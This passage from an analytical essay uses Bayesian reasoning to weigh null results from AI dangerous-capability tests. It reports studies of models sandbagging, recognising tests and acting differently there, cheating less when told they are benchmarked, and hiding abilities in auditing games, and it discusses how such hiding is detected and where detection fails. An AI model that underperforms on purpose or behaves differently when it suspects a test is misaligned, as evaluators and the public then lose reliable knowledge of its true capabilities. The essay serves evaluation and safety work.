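Greenblatt and colleagues list several reasons why a password-locked model may be easier to unlock than a model whose ability is hidden naturally. The password-locked model follows a simple rule, whereas a naturally hidden ability may depend on context in complicated ways. The password-locked model has also recently been trained to perform the task well, so that behaviour may be easy to bring out. In a toy experiment with very small models, those locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock as those locked by later fine-tuning, though the number was still small.

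Password-locked models also test only whether a method can recover a capability that some prompt would bring out, and not whether a team can build a good scaffold. GPT-4 Turbo's failure on Meta's tests had little to do with a hidden skill, so a team could unlock every password-locked model it was given and still fail to give GPT-4 Turbo a debugger.

Controls can also make testers seem worse at finding capabilities than they are. A control built to defeat testers may hide a capability better than an ordinary model that only needs better instructions. Taylor and colleagues think their models may be harder to detect than models that sandbag by accident, because the team trained the behaviour in directly. They also think it might be harder to elicit capabilities from models that sandbag because of their own goals than from password-locked ones. Using both kinds of control would at least show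 testers how much their *q* depends on the difference.

### Controls exist only for what someone can already do

A positive control requires a model known to have the capability. For most cyberattacks, testers can use a model that has already broken into the simulated network. For a capability such as CB-2, the ability to replace the rare experts who could develop a new weapon, there may be no such model. Testers can substitute a harmless task that seems to need similar skills, but this measures their *q* only for the harmless task, and someone has to argue that it also applies to the dangerous capability.

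For the same reason, controls tend to make *q* look too high. Every control contains a capability that some method has already elicited, so no set of controls can include the kind that nobody has managed to elicit. In the earlier example that split the 30% prior between detectable and hidden forms of the capability, testers could use controls to measure only the 0.95 sensitivity to the detectable form. The overall figure of 0.63 also depends on how likely the hidden form is, which testers have to estimate from judgement or from the record of how often new methods have succeeded where older ones failed.

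### When the demonstrations run out

Fine-tuning on correct examples was the most dependable method in several of these studies, but someone has to produce the examples. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that this kind of elicitation may be unreliable when a model's hidden ability exceeds that of the people demonstrating the task. In their work with Llama 7B, mediocre demonstrations usually left much of the skill hidden, which suggests that testers would miss much of the model's ability in such cases.

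Testers who can't do a task may still recognise when it has been done. In one of Jang and colleagues' experiments, the researchers recovered a programming skill using only the good examples from a smaller model. Programs are easy to check by running them. Reinforcement learning also relies on checking results. Taylor and colleagues suggest using it for open-ended work such as research, where nobody can write a model answer, as long as judges can grade the results reliably.

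Where judges can't do that either, testers would have to train the model on tasks they can check and hope that the improvement spreads to the tasks they can't. The improvement did spread with Cedar, which was hiding its abilities broadly. A worked example of a hard science question also raised its score on the hacking puzzles by 17 points. The improvement hardly spread with Oak, which was hiding only one ability. For a weapon that no human has designed, testers would have no expert to write the demonstrations and no safe way to check whether the model's answer was right.

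## What if the model refuses or deliberately underperforms?

Password-locked models fail because researchers trained them to. A model in a real test may also fail at something it can do. Its safety training may make it refuse, its developer may have arranged for it to do badly, or it may choose to do badly. The last two are both called sandbagging.

The earlier claim was that a criminal group could use the model to break into a company network in at least one attempt out of a hundred. If that is true, refusal or sandbagging makes a null result more likely. If it is false, the test would produce a null result anyway. The likelihood ratio therefore moves towards 1, and a null result is weaker evidence about whether the model is capable.

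### Refusals

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) defines inability as being unable to do something "even absent any safeguards". By that definition, a refusal can be evidence that the safeguards work but not that the ability is missing.

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) show in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that two models can seem equally harmless from their refusals alone, even when one knows much more about a dangerous subject. They gave four models multiple-choice questions on hazardous chemistry, which the models almost never refused. They then turned the questions into open requests and kept the 39 that a safety filter rated unsafe. OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro each complied with only 10% to 15% of these requests, but on the multiple-choice questions o1 scored 70% to 75% and Gemini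 about 45%.

Suppose a model would succeed in 10% of runs if it always tried, but refuses nine times out of ten, whether or not the run would have succeeded. Its overall success rate is then 1%, and the test's sensitivity, the chance of seeing at least one success in ten attempts, falls from 65% to 10%.

Attackers also meet refusals, which protect the public to some extent. But attackers can keep rewording a request until it works, remove the refusals by fine-tuning if the developer allows it, or steal the weights. Bowen and colleagues therefore treat test results from the released version as a lower bound on the harm an attacker could do.

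Testers may be scoring a different model's answers without realizing it. Help Net Security reports that when Fable 5.2 blocks a cybersecurity or biology request, Anthropic answers it with an earlier model, using Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology.

The usual remedy is to test a "helpful-only" version, trained to comply with every request. This training need not damage the model's skills. When Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3 models in this way, the models refused far less and did about as well on the chemistry questions. But developers have used such labels loosely. Meta described some of its cybersecurity tests as "without guardrails", yet the models still refused requests, and Anthropic did not say how often its "low-refusal" versions refused.

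Bowen and colleagues also found that independent evaluators mostly tested the released versions of models. Some outside evaluators now get more access. SecureBio, for example, had access to GPT-6.2 Astra without biological safeguards. Developers use such versions too. Anthropic tested a helpful-only variant of Opus 5.5 on running a simulated covert influence campaign and found it more capable than Opus 5 and slightly less capable than Mythos 5.1.

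### Low scores that a developer arranges

*Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* credits van der Weij and colleagues with showing that models can do badly on dangerous-capability tests while keeping their general performance. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a sceptical review of research on AI scheming, describes the founding experiment. The researchers told the model to answer wrongly whenever a correct answer might provide dangerous information. It did so, although it answered the same questions correctly under ordinary instructions.

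A developer trying to stay under a regulator's threshold could therefore, in principle, lower a model's biology score without ruining the product. The experiment shows only that this is possible, not how often developers do it.

A developer might also cause underperformance by accident. Taylor and colleagues suggest this could happen when a developer tries to remove dangerous knowledge but only suppresses it. They also warn that training a model not to refuse may remove explicit refusals and leave it underperforming without saying so. Testers can see a refusal in the transcript, whereas a poor answer looks like a lack of skill.

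### Underperformance that the model chooses

*Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) reports that Meinke and colleagues (2024) saw some leading models underperform strategically without being told to. How spontaneous such behaviour is depends on the set-up, because researchers can give a model a reason to underperform without instructing it to. In an experiment described in *Lessons from a Chimp*, researchers gave a model the goal of advancing human progress through mathematical research and told it that it would not be deployed if it got more than half the answers right. The model did worse than it did without that warning, and wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform.

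Let *h* be the probability that a capable model hides its ability throughout a test that it recognises. Testers then find the ability only if the model does not hide it and their procedure would have found it anyway:

effective sensitivity = *q* × (1 − *h*)

If false positives are negligible, the likelihood ratio of a null result is 1 − *q*(1 − *h*). The table uses *q* = 0.9 and the earlier 30% prior.

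| Chance of hiding (*h*) | Effective sensitivity | Likelihood ratio of a null | Chance that the model is capable after a null |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 4% |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.19 | 8% |
| 0.25 | 0.68 | 0.33 | 12% |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 19% |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 28% |

At an *h* of 0.5, the likelihood ratio rises from 0.1 to 0.55, so the test roughly halves the odds instead of cutting them to a tenth. The formula assumes that the model always recognises the test. If it recognises the test only a quarter of the time, the chance of hiding is a quarter of *h*, and the ratio is about 0.21.

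Hidden capabilities matter to the public because a model that underperforms only when it thinks it is being tested would still give an attacker its full ability.

### How well models recognise tests

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured whether models can tell tests from real use. They collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real conversations and coding sessions, and asked twelve models which kind each was. Each model's score was the probability that it rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The scores ran from 0.76 to 0.89, and within each developer's family the newest model did best.

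These scores also depend on elicitation. Using the same questions for every model, instead of choosing the best for each, lowered the score by up to 0.08. Models' judgments of transcripts also depended partly on which model had written them, and they rated Claude's as the most like real use.

A model that can recognise a test when asked may not notice one unprompted. Some models write in their reasoning that they suspect a test, but Li and colleagues treat the rate of such remarks as a lower bound on how often models notice, because a model may notice without writing it down. Developers therefore also look for signs of recognition in a model's internal signals. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports that Anthropic found such signs in about 26% of problems from one software benchmark and 16% of a test of destructive coding, compared with under 1% of real conversations.

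The newest models seem to notice more often when they are being tested. Anthropic reported in its Claude Sonnet 5 system card that the model voiced suspicion of being tested significantly more than earlier models did. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Mowshowitz (thezvi) reads Google's safety report on the model as showing much higher awareness of tests, and mixed evidence on whether this affected the results.

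For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had an AI investigator examine internal signals in transcripts of its behavioural audits. In 43% of the transcripts, the signals linked awareness of a test to something the model chose to do, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of the effect's size or even its direction. Anthropic's August risk report lists among its limitations the possibility that awareness is more common than the company believes.

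Models can behave differently when they recognise a test. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, trained models not to covertly pursue their own aims. *The Evaluation Differential* recounts that the training reduced covert behaviour but also made the models more aware of their situation, so some of the improvement may have come from models that behaved well because they suspected a test. Schoen and colleagues (2025) found that adding thoughts about being tested to models' written reasoning, or removing them, changed how often the models acted covertly. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that when Knecht and colleagues did the same with openly available reasoning models, it had at most small effects on their answers.

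*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment, which the author calls very tentative, in a test environment that tempted models to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying the environment was a benchmark. The same sentence barely affected Fable 5.1, whose cheating rate went from 57% to 53%.

These results are about how models behave, so they do not give a value for *h*. A model that cheats less when it thinks someone is watching may still do its best on a hacking test. Recognizing a test can even raise a model's score, because the model may then try to cheat, as OpenAI's models did when they broke into Hugging Face.

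### How far the remedies work

Removing refusals does little against sandbagging. In the auditing game, the searchers trained the suspect models to comply with harmful requests. Refusals fell almost to zero, but scores on most tasks also fell. Earlier studies had recovered hidden skills with this kind of training, but Taylor and colleagues point out that those studies often used training examples much closer to the tests.

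Fine-tuning on a worked example of the task recovered the hidden skills, at least in hindsight. If it undid the hiding four times out of five, an *h* of 0.5 would fall to 0.1, and the likelihood ratio in the table would fall from 0.55 to 0.19. Taylor and colleagues give reasons why it may work less well on other models. A model might perform well whenever it suspects it is being trained and still underperform elsewhere. Examples written by a different model may also disrupt a reasoning model's thinking and so lower its score.

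Testers can also check whether a model scores lower on dangerous tasks than its other scores would predict, since scores on different tests tend to rise together as models improve. This would probably expose the selective underperformance that van der Weij and colleagues produced. It would miss a model that underperforms equally on everything, like Cedar in the auditing game. The searchers gave only a 25% probability that Cedar was hiding anything.

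The searchers were 95% confident that Yew was hiding capabilities, but it was hiding nothing. Yew was a copy of a small Llama model, padded with layers that did nothing so that it looked bigger, and the searchers expected a model of that size to perform better. The rules of the game probably inflated their stated confidence. The rules also barred them from comparing the suspect models with one another or working out which original models the suspects came from. A developer can make such comparisons, so its trend check should be better than theirs.

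Another check is to look for failures that don't make sense, such as missing easy questions while getting hard ones right. This worked well in a practice round, where obviously deliberate mistakes in the transcripts exposed one of the two models that were hiding capabilities. In the final round, the check misled the searchers. An automated analyst saw that Baobab, a model that was hiding nothing, had scored 49.9% on a science test, and took this as a possible sign that it was aiming for an unremarkable score.

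In the option-order study, a small Llama model told to underperform did so largely by favouring certain answer positions, a habit testers can detect by shuffling the options. According to the study, a more sophisticated model could avoid this pattern.

### Does sandbagging explain the nulls seen so far?

Deliberate underperformance (sandbagging) probably explains few failures to find a capability. *Lessons from a Chimp* points out that the clearest demonstrations relied on telling a model to fail or telling it that success would stop its deployment. Ordinary under-elicitation has a long record and is enough to explain GPT-4 Turbo's failure on Meta's tests. In the auditing game, training on one worked example also raised the score of Baobab, a model that was not sandbagging, by 10 percentage points on the science questions, so a jump after better elicitation is not a sign of sandbagging.

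Taylor and colleagues take the threat of sandbagging seriously, but they think today's models probably could not do it without sometimes being caught unless someone had trained them to. They give no strong assurance of this. Either way, they note that fine-tuning a model on the task can correct both refusal and deliberate underperformance.

The sceptical view is weaker as a guide to future tests, because sandbagging matters more as elicitation improves. If *q* is 0.3, an *h* of 0.05 raises the likelihood ratio of a null only from 0.70 to about 0.72. If *q* is 0.99, the same *h* raises it about sixfold, from 0.01 to 0.06. Like the chance of a faulty scaffold, *h* sets a lower limit on the ratio. The earlier release decision required a ratio of 0.023, so even a procedure that never missed an ability the model was willing to show would suffice only if the chance of hiding were below about 2.3%.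 Published figures on how often models notice tests can't establish that the chance is this low, because they don't measure how often noticing lowers a capability score.

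## Why do repeated null results add up to less than their number suggests?

A developer may report a long list of tests that all found nothing. Multiplying the results together overstates the evidence if the tests tend to miss the capability for the same reasons. Suppose each of ten tests has a sensitivity of 0.5 and false positives are negligible. One null result halves the odds that the model is capable, so treating all ten as independent would multiply the odds by 0.5^10, or about 0.001. A 30% prior would fall to about 0.04%.

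This multiplication is correct only if the tests miss a capable model independently of one another. Flight 447's beacons had failed, so the thirty-first day of listening for them added nothing to the first. Similarly, if ten capability tests all use a scaffold that lacks a necessary tool, all ten will miss the capability.

Let *b* be the probability that the whole approach is blind, meaning that none of the tests could find the capability in a model that has it. With probability 1 − *b* the approach works, and each test finds the capability with probability *q*. The likelihood ratio after *n* null results is then

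*b* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *q*)^*n*

More tests shrink the second term towards zero but leave *b* unchanged, so the ratio cannot fall below *b*. The table uses a *q* of 0.5 and a 30% prior.

| Null results | Chance that the model is capable, if the tests are independent | Chance that it is capable, if *b* = 0.2 | Chance that the approach was blind, if *b* = 0.2 and the model is capable |
|---|---|---|---|
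| 1 | 18% | 20% | 33% |
| 2 | 10% | 15% | 50% |
| 3 | 5% | 11% | 67% |
| 5 | 1.3% | 9% | 89% |
| 10 | 0.04% | 8% | 99.6% |
| 100 | practically 0 | 8% | practically 100% |

After ten null results, there is still about an 8% chance that the model is capable, roughly 190 times what it would be if the tests were independent. The first null result multiplies the odds that it is capable by 0.6, the fifth by 0.9 and the tenth by 0.996. The release decision discussed earlier required a likelihood ratio of 0.023, so no number of these tests would justify release if *b* is 0.2.

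The last column matters if somebody later gets the model to do the task. If the tests were independent, the testers had a one-in-a-thousand run of bad luck. With a *b* of 0.2, their method almost certainly could never have found the capability, and they should distrust the null results it gave for other models.

Positive controls don't measure *b* well, because they include only capabilities that some method has already found. The design effect, which corrects for prompts that resemble one another, doesn't fully allow for a blind spot either. With that correction, the ten tests here would count as four, and the ratio would be 0.13 instead of 0.20.

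### What the tests have in common

The value of *b* depends on what the tests share. In *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, Claveau and Grenier call two pieces of evidence varied, in one sense, if most of the reasons why one would be unreliable do not apply to the other. The table lists the most obvious reasons for unreliability that capability tests share.

| What the tests share | How they could all miss the capability | What would remove the shared cause |
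|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | It lacks a tool or connection that the task needs | A scaffold that another team builds from scratch |
| Token budget | Every run stops before successes begin | Some runs with a much larger budget |
| Task set | It leaves out the kind of work the model does best | Tasks by authors who have not seen the first set |
| Threat model | Every test follows the same route to harm | Specialists who look for other routes |
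| Staff training | People try the same prompts and give up at the same point | Testers with a different background |
| The model's strategy | The model underperforms whenever it recognises a test | Fine-tuning on worked examples |

Palisade's scaffold lacked a connection to other machines, a fault shared across its tests. A limit of 20 million tokens on AISI's simulated attack would have been a shared fault in the budget.

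Claveau and Grenier describe a second sense of variety, in which the pieces of evidence concern different aspects of the hypothesis. A developer who adds fifty new hacking tasks to a test set increases variety in this sense. But if the scaffold, budget and staff stay the same, so do the reasons the tests might be unreliable, and *b* hardly changes.

Null results from different organisations may also share a cause. If two institutes test a model through the same interface with the same filters switched on, those filters can produce a null result for both. Testers who have read the same papers may also use the same prompts.

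### Why one bottleneck limits all the evidence

Kaur reaches a similar conclusion through the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. If A affects C only through B, then observations of C cannot carry more information about A than B does. For example, a hundred photographs of a blurred photograph contain no more information about the original scene than the blurred photograph does.

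Kaur applies this to a model that infers it is being tested and adopts a single policy for the whole evaluation. The model's true ability affects the policy, and the policy determines the results. Together, the tests therefore cannot provide more evidence than seeing the policy itself would, however much each test seems to provide on its own.

Suppose a capable model has a 20% chance of deliberately looking incapable on every test, while an incapable model always looks incapable. A capable model then has at least a 20% chance of producing any number of null results in a row, so the likelihood ratio can't fall below 0.2, and the nulls provide at most 2.3 bits of evidence. Ten tests with a *q* of 0.5 would provide one bit each, or ten in total, if their results were independent.

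The limit depends on the model making one choice for all the tests. If it instead decided separately for each test, with a 20% chance of hiding its ability each time, each test would find the capability 40% of the time. Ten nulls would then have a ratio of 0.6^10, or 0.006. A single test has an average sensitivity of 0.4 either way, but ten nulls are about 33 times weaker as evidence when the model makes a single choice. Testers who know only how often a model hides its ability in one test therefore can't tell how strong the evidence from a series of tests is.

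The inequality also applies to what testers do after the runs. Regrading the same results, combining them into an index or reporting them under more headings cannot add evidence that the runs did not contain, although a better grader may recover evidence that a poor one missed.

Kaur concedes that the bottleneck argument does not prove that adaptive testing, in which each attempt builds on the last, must stay within the limits calculated for fixed test sets. Kaur thinks the most important open question about those limits is how well adaptive testing works for rare harms.

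### Can agreement lower confidence?

*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) studies what happens when evidence agrees too well, and it includes a formula of the same form. One of its examples is encryption. Many encryption systems need large prime numbers, and computers check each candidate with the Rabin–Miller test, which catches a number that is not prime at least 75% of the time. The probability that such a number passes *k* rounds is at most 4^−*k*. Engineers often aim for 2^−128, which takes 64 rounds.

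Gunn and colleagues point out that a cosmic ray could flip a bit in memory and make the program accept every number. They put the chance of this at about 2.6 × 10^−13 over a month. After about 21 rounds, a flipped bit is more likely than bad luck to explain a missed number, and more rounds barely reduce the error rate. The true error rate is more than 2^80 times the target. Engineers can reduce it with memory that detects flipped bits, which lowers *b*.

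In the encryption example, confidence stops rising but does not fall. It does fall in another example, where witnesses try to pick a criminal out of a police line-up. Gunn and colleagues take their error rates from an experiment in which witnesses picked a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. They also assume a 1% chance that the line-up is biased, in which case each witness picks the suspect 90% of the time whether or not he is guilty.

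On those figures, with a 50% prior, the probability of guilt is about 94% if three witnesses all pick the suspect, but only about 59% if ten do. Honest witnesses at a fair line-up would often fail to recognise even a guilty man, so ten out of ten suggests that something has gone wrong with the line-up. Gunn and colleagues connect this to a rule in ancient Jewish law that a defendant went free if all 23 judges of the Sanhedrin voted to convict him of a capital crime.

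This effect occurs only if a working test would sometimes give a different answer. A test with no false positives always gives a null for a model that lacks the capability, so a long run of nulls from such a model is no sign that the test is faulty. The likelihood ratio falls to *b* and stays there.

Confidence can fall when *f* is not close to zero. Kaur's discriminating red-team campaign, for example, succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. Five independent failures would give 15.85 bits of evidence, enough to make the probability that the model is dangerous negligible. Suppose, however, that there is a 5% chance that something makes every campaign fail, whether the model is dangerous or acceptable.

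| Failed campaigns | Likelihood ratio with no shared fault | Likelihood ratio with a 5% chance of a shared fault | Chance that the model is dangerous, from a 30% prior, with that chance of a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 6.4% |
| 3 | 0.0014 | 0.069 | 2.9% |
| 5 | 0.00002 | 0.082 | 3.4% |
| 10 | practically 0 | 0.13 | 5.3% |
| 20 | practically 0 | 0.30 | 11.5% |

The evidence that the model is acceptable is strongest after three failures. After twenty, the model looks more dangerous than it did after one. Even an acceptable model would probably have succeeded at least once by then if the campaign were working, so twenty failures raise the chance that the campaign is faulty from 5% to about 38%, and a faulty campaign provides no evidence about the model.

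Testers can look for a scaffold fault that makes every attempt fail by including tasks that safe models usually pass. If a model fails those too, the testers should check the scaffold before they conclude anything about the model. Passing an easy task shows that the scaffold can record a success, but the scaffold may still hide a dangerous capability, because a token budget that is ample for the easy task may be far too small for the dangerous one.

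### Does varied evidence always help?

Using several different tests is the obvious remedy, but it may not strengthen the evidence. Bovens and Hartmann, in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, show that agreeing results from several independent instruments do not always confirm a hypothesis more than agreeing results from one. The claim that they do is a plausible version of what philosophers call the variety-of-evidence thesis, which Hartmann and Bovens (2001) state in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis and the Reliability of Instruments*.

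In their model, an instrument is either perfectly reliable, with probability *r*, or it ignores the facts and gives a favourable report at random, with probability *a*. Two agreeing reports from two instruments are better evidence than two from the same instrument only if

2(1 − *a*)(1 − *r*) < 1

Two null results from the same grader can be stronger evidence that a capability is absent than one null from each of two graders. Suppose an automated grader has a 30% chance of being accurate, and otherwise fails 20% of answers at random and passes the rest. Two nulls from one such grader have a likelihood ratio of 0.085 for the capability being present rather than absent, compared with 0.10 for one null from each of two independent graders. A random grader would seldom fail two answers in a row, so the second null makes it more probable that the grader is accurate.

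A blind test gives a null every time, so *a* is 1 and the left side of the inequality is 0. Two tests are then always better than one. Repeating a test can therefore help rule out a grader that passes answers at random, but it cannot reveal a scaffold that fails every time.

Claveau (2013) objects to treating unreliable sources as random. He finds that if they are systematically biased instead, the thesis that more varied evidence gives stronger confirmation holds again, with a qualification for partly independent sources. Systematic bias fits capability testing better, because a missing tool or a short token limit produces the same failure on every run. Claveau and Grenier extend the analysis and find that, other things being equal, sources with fully independent reliability always confirm a hypothesis more than sources with shared reliability.

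They also show that testing a different aspect of the hypothesis can backfire. In a case adapted from one of their numerical examples, a dangerous task requires two skills, and testers test each one separately with the same scaffold. A capable model fails each test only 1% of the time, but a model without the capability fails each only 33% of the time, because many harmless models have the skills anyway. There is a 75% chance that the scaffold works. If it does not, it makes every test fail 33% of the time and every test pass the rest of the time.

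If testers begin with even odds, one failure raises the probability that the capability is absent from 50% to 79%. A second failure, on the other skill, then lowers it to 67%. Two failures would be unusual even for an incapable model, so the chance that the scaffold is making everything fail rises from 8% to 39% after the first and to 67% after the second. If the testers had repeated the first test instead, the probability that the capability is absent would have stayed at 79%, because the calculation is based on the same test always giving the same result.

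This reversal can happen only if a capable model is more likely to pass the test than an incapable model is to fail it. Tests of ordinary skills, such as writing a short program, may well meet that condition, but tests of the full dangerous task usually do not, because a model without the capability will almost always fail them.

For tests whose only fault is that they may be blind, a short calculation shows that variety always helps. Take two tests with the same *b* and *q*, and let *j* be the chance that both are blind to the capability. The likelihood ratio of two nulls is

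*j* + 2(*b* − *j*)(1 − *q*) + (1 − 2*b* + *j*)(1 − *q*)²

Two null results are stronger evidence that a capability is absent when the tests' blind spots overlap less. Each test has a chance *b* of being blind to the capability, and a test that isn't blind has a chance *q* of detecting it if it is present. If *j* is the chance that both tests are blind, any increase in *j* raises the chance that both miss a capability that is present by *q*² times as much. With a *b* of 0.2 and a *q* of 0.5, the chance that both miss it is 0.40 if the tests share their blind spot completely and 0.36 if their blind spots are independent.

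The gap is small after two nulls and grows with more tests. The result assumes that the two tests are equally good. Claveau and Grenier conclude that the variety-of-evidence thesis is a rule of thumb with frequent exceptions, partly because partial independence sometimes weakens confirmation in their model. Those exceptions occur only when sources can err in both directions, so they matter less for nulls from tests that rarely report a false success.

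### Nulls on successive models

A developer may test each new model for the same capability and find nothing every time, but each result concerns a different model. A null result for last year's model does not show that this year's model lacks the capability, because the developer built the new one to do more. The developer would also find nothing every time if the test could not detect the capability.

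Suppose there is a 30% chance that a capability has appeared by the fifth generation of models, that it is equally likely to first appear in each generation, and that it persists once it appears. The developer tests every generation with the same method, which has a 20% chance of being blind to the capability and otherwise finds it 90% of the time. A null result for the fifth model alone would leave about an 11% chance that the model has the capability. Null results for all five leave about 8.5%, so the four earlier tests barely change the estimate for the current model. After all five, the chance that the method is blind has risen from 20% to 26%.

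Repeated null results can be a warning that the tests are missing the capability if experts had strongly expected it to appear. If they had given it a 90% chance of appearing by the fifth generation, five nulls would raise the chance that the method cannot detect the capability to 68% and still leave a 66% chance that the fifth model has it. A reader who treats the nulls as five independent pieces of evidence about one system would instead conclude that the capability is probably absent.

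A later success helps to validate earlier null results. Mythos Preview's completion of AISI's simulated attack showed that the set-up could record a complete success, so a fault in the network probably did not cause earlier models' failures. Those models may still have been capable of completing the attack, since some had only five attempts. Developers have no such success for CB-2, the threshold for replacing rare weapons experts. Repeated results below that threshold therefore cannot show whether the tests would detect a model that crossed it.

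*Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* models the same problem over time, with tests that may not keep pace with the models. It places danger on a single scale, and new models move up the scale by one unit per time step. Testers have a detection rate at each level. The probability that they fail to notice a model past a threshold is

exp(−total detection rate between the threshold and the model's true level)

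The paper's illustrations use a scale from 0 to 10, with the threshold at 5. One set of tests has a detection rate of 2 per unit of danger, and the other has a rate of 0.5. The table also shows what happens if either rate drops to 0.1 above level 6, for instance because the testers could not afford to write harder tests.

| Detection rate | Chance of missing the crossing altogether | Average delay, if testers notice |
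|---|---|---|
| 2 at every level | below 0.01% | 0.5 steps |
| 0.5 at every level | 8% | 1.5 steps |
| 2, then 0.1 above level 6 | 9% | just under 0.5 steps |
| 0.5, then 0.1 above level 6 | 41% | 1.27 steps |

For the weaker tests, the drop in sensitivity makes a miss five times as likely. The average delay falls from 1.5 steps to 1.27, but only because it leaves out missed crossings, which now include many that testers would have noticed late. If the threshold is higher than the level at which testing weakens, both sets of tests miss the crossing more than 80% of the time. Before the models arrive, testers therefore need tests that are harder than the threshold requires.

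Weak tests that miss the highest levels of danger also make the measured trend flatten even though the true danger keeps rising. The paper describes a scenario in which funding for tests falls while models keep improving, and it would be hard to tell whether danger was growing more slowly or the tests had become worse.

The figures are illustrations, and the paper explains that detection rates are difficult to work out from real evaluations. It also assumes that results carry over from one model to the next if the tests stay the same. Under this assumption, rerunning an old test set on a new model gives information only about the levels the model has just reached.

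The formula treats misses at different levels as independent, so it leaves out shared blind spots. If *b* is 0.2, even the tests with a detection rate of 2 at every level would miss the crossing 20% of the time.

### What does add up

Null results add up when they come from methods that fail for different reasons. Suppose testers have three methods of checking for a cyberattack capability, such as an in-house scaffold, a prize contest in which outsiders build their own, and fine-tuning on worked examples. Each method independently has a 20% chance of being blind, and otherwise has a *q* of 0.5. The table compares ways of using these methods, starting from a 30% prior, when every run gives a null.

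| Plan | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the model is capable |
|---|---|---|
| Ten runs of one method | 0.20 | 7.9% |
| One run of each of three methods | 0.22 | 8.5% |
| Ten runs, split 4, 3 and 3 among the three methods | 0.0225 | 1.0% |
| The same split, with a 5% chance that all three share a blind spot | 0.071 | 3.0% |

Three nulls from dissimilar tests are almost as strong evidence as ten from similar ones. Splitting the ten runs among the three methods makes the evidence about nine times stronger, which just meets the ratio of 0.023 that the release decision required. But a 5% chance that the methods share a blind spot is enough to miss that ratio. The methods might all rest on the same threat model, or the model might underperform in all three.

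Building a new method costs more than repeating an old one, so testers have to decide when to switch. After one null, a second from the same method multiplies the odds that the capability is present by 0.67, while the first null from a new method multiplies them by 0.6. If a new method costs as much as four more runs of the old one, the extra runs are the better use of money after one or two nulls. After three, the new method is better, because four more nulls from the old one would multiply the odds by 0.69, compared with 0.6 for one null from the new method.

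The new method must also have a reasonable chance of working. Suppose three different methods each had a 40% chance of being blind and a *q* of only 0.25 when they worked. One null from each would leave a 21% chance that the model is capable, compared with 8% after ten null runs of the better method. Adding a hurried questionnaire and a half-finished scaffold to a good test set makes the evidence more varied but only slightly stronger.

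## When does a failed test give good evidence that a capability is absent?

A failed test is strong evidence that a capability is absent when a model with the capability would almost certainly have passed. Broken scaffolds, hidden skills and shared blind spots are reasons to check how a particular test might have missed a capability, but they don't make every failed test equally doubtful. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* gives GPT-2, a language model from 2019, as an example of a model whose design rules out a capability. Its architecture and training data show that it cannot process audio, so it could not secretly transcribe phone calls.

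Test design alone rarely settles whether a dangerous capability is absent, but a weak model's failures can still be convincing evidence. GPT-3.5 Turbo hardly improved when Glazunov and Brand gave it the tools that took GPT-4 Turbo to a perfect score. On The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulated attack, GPT-4o stopped making progress early while newer models kept going, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. If better elicitation could turn any model into a skilled attacker, these two models should have improved more. The GPT-4o result is weaker evidence because AISI gave that model at most 10 million tokens per attempt and the newest models 100 million.

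### Failing something easy

Suppose again that a model counts as capable if it could break into a well-defended company network for a criminal group in at least 1% of attempts, and that testers start with a 30% estimate that this model is capable. The model fails the full attack ten times. A model with a 1% success rate would fail all ten attempts 90% of the time, so the estimate falls only to 28%.

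Suppose the model also keeps failing a simple exercise, such as listing the machines on a network and the services they run. If 2% of capable models and 50% of the others would fail it, the likelihood ratio is 0.02/0.5, or 0.04. Failing the exercise is therefore much stronger evidence than failing the attack, and it lowers the estimate from 30% to 1.7%.

The 2% has to include the chance that the test was faulty, so testers should confirm that another model can pass the exercise with the same scaffold. The skill being tested must also be necessary for the dangerous capability. If there is a 10% chance that a capable model would use a route that doesn't need the skill, and would then fail the exercise as often as an incapable model, the ratio rises to 0.136 and the estimate falls only to 5.5%.

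Google DeepMind relied on a prerequisite of this kind in its published safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The company argued that a model covertly pursuing its own aims could cause severe harm only if it understood its own situation and was as stealthy as the most skilled humans, and that Gemini lacked at least one of these abilities.

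Six outside reviewers looked for counter-examples to the idea that a model needs stealth to cause severe harm. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes two accidents in which ordinary controls failed. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, bad code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Neither accident involved stealth, so a model with access to a similarly sensitive system might not need it either. The Knight Capital loss is below the reviewers' $1 billion financial threshold for severe harm, but the CrowdStrike case is enough to support their point.

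### A wide margin

A model that scores far below the threshold may still be below it after testers correct their mistakes. AISI's larger token budget, for example, let the best models reliably do cyber tasks about seven times as long. Suppose the dangerous attack takes a skilled person 20 hours. With the same gain, a model that manages ten-minute tasks would reach only 70 minutes, while one that manages four-hour tasks would reach 28 hours and pass the threshold.

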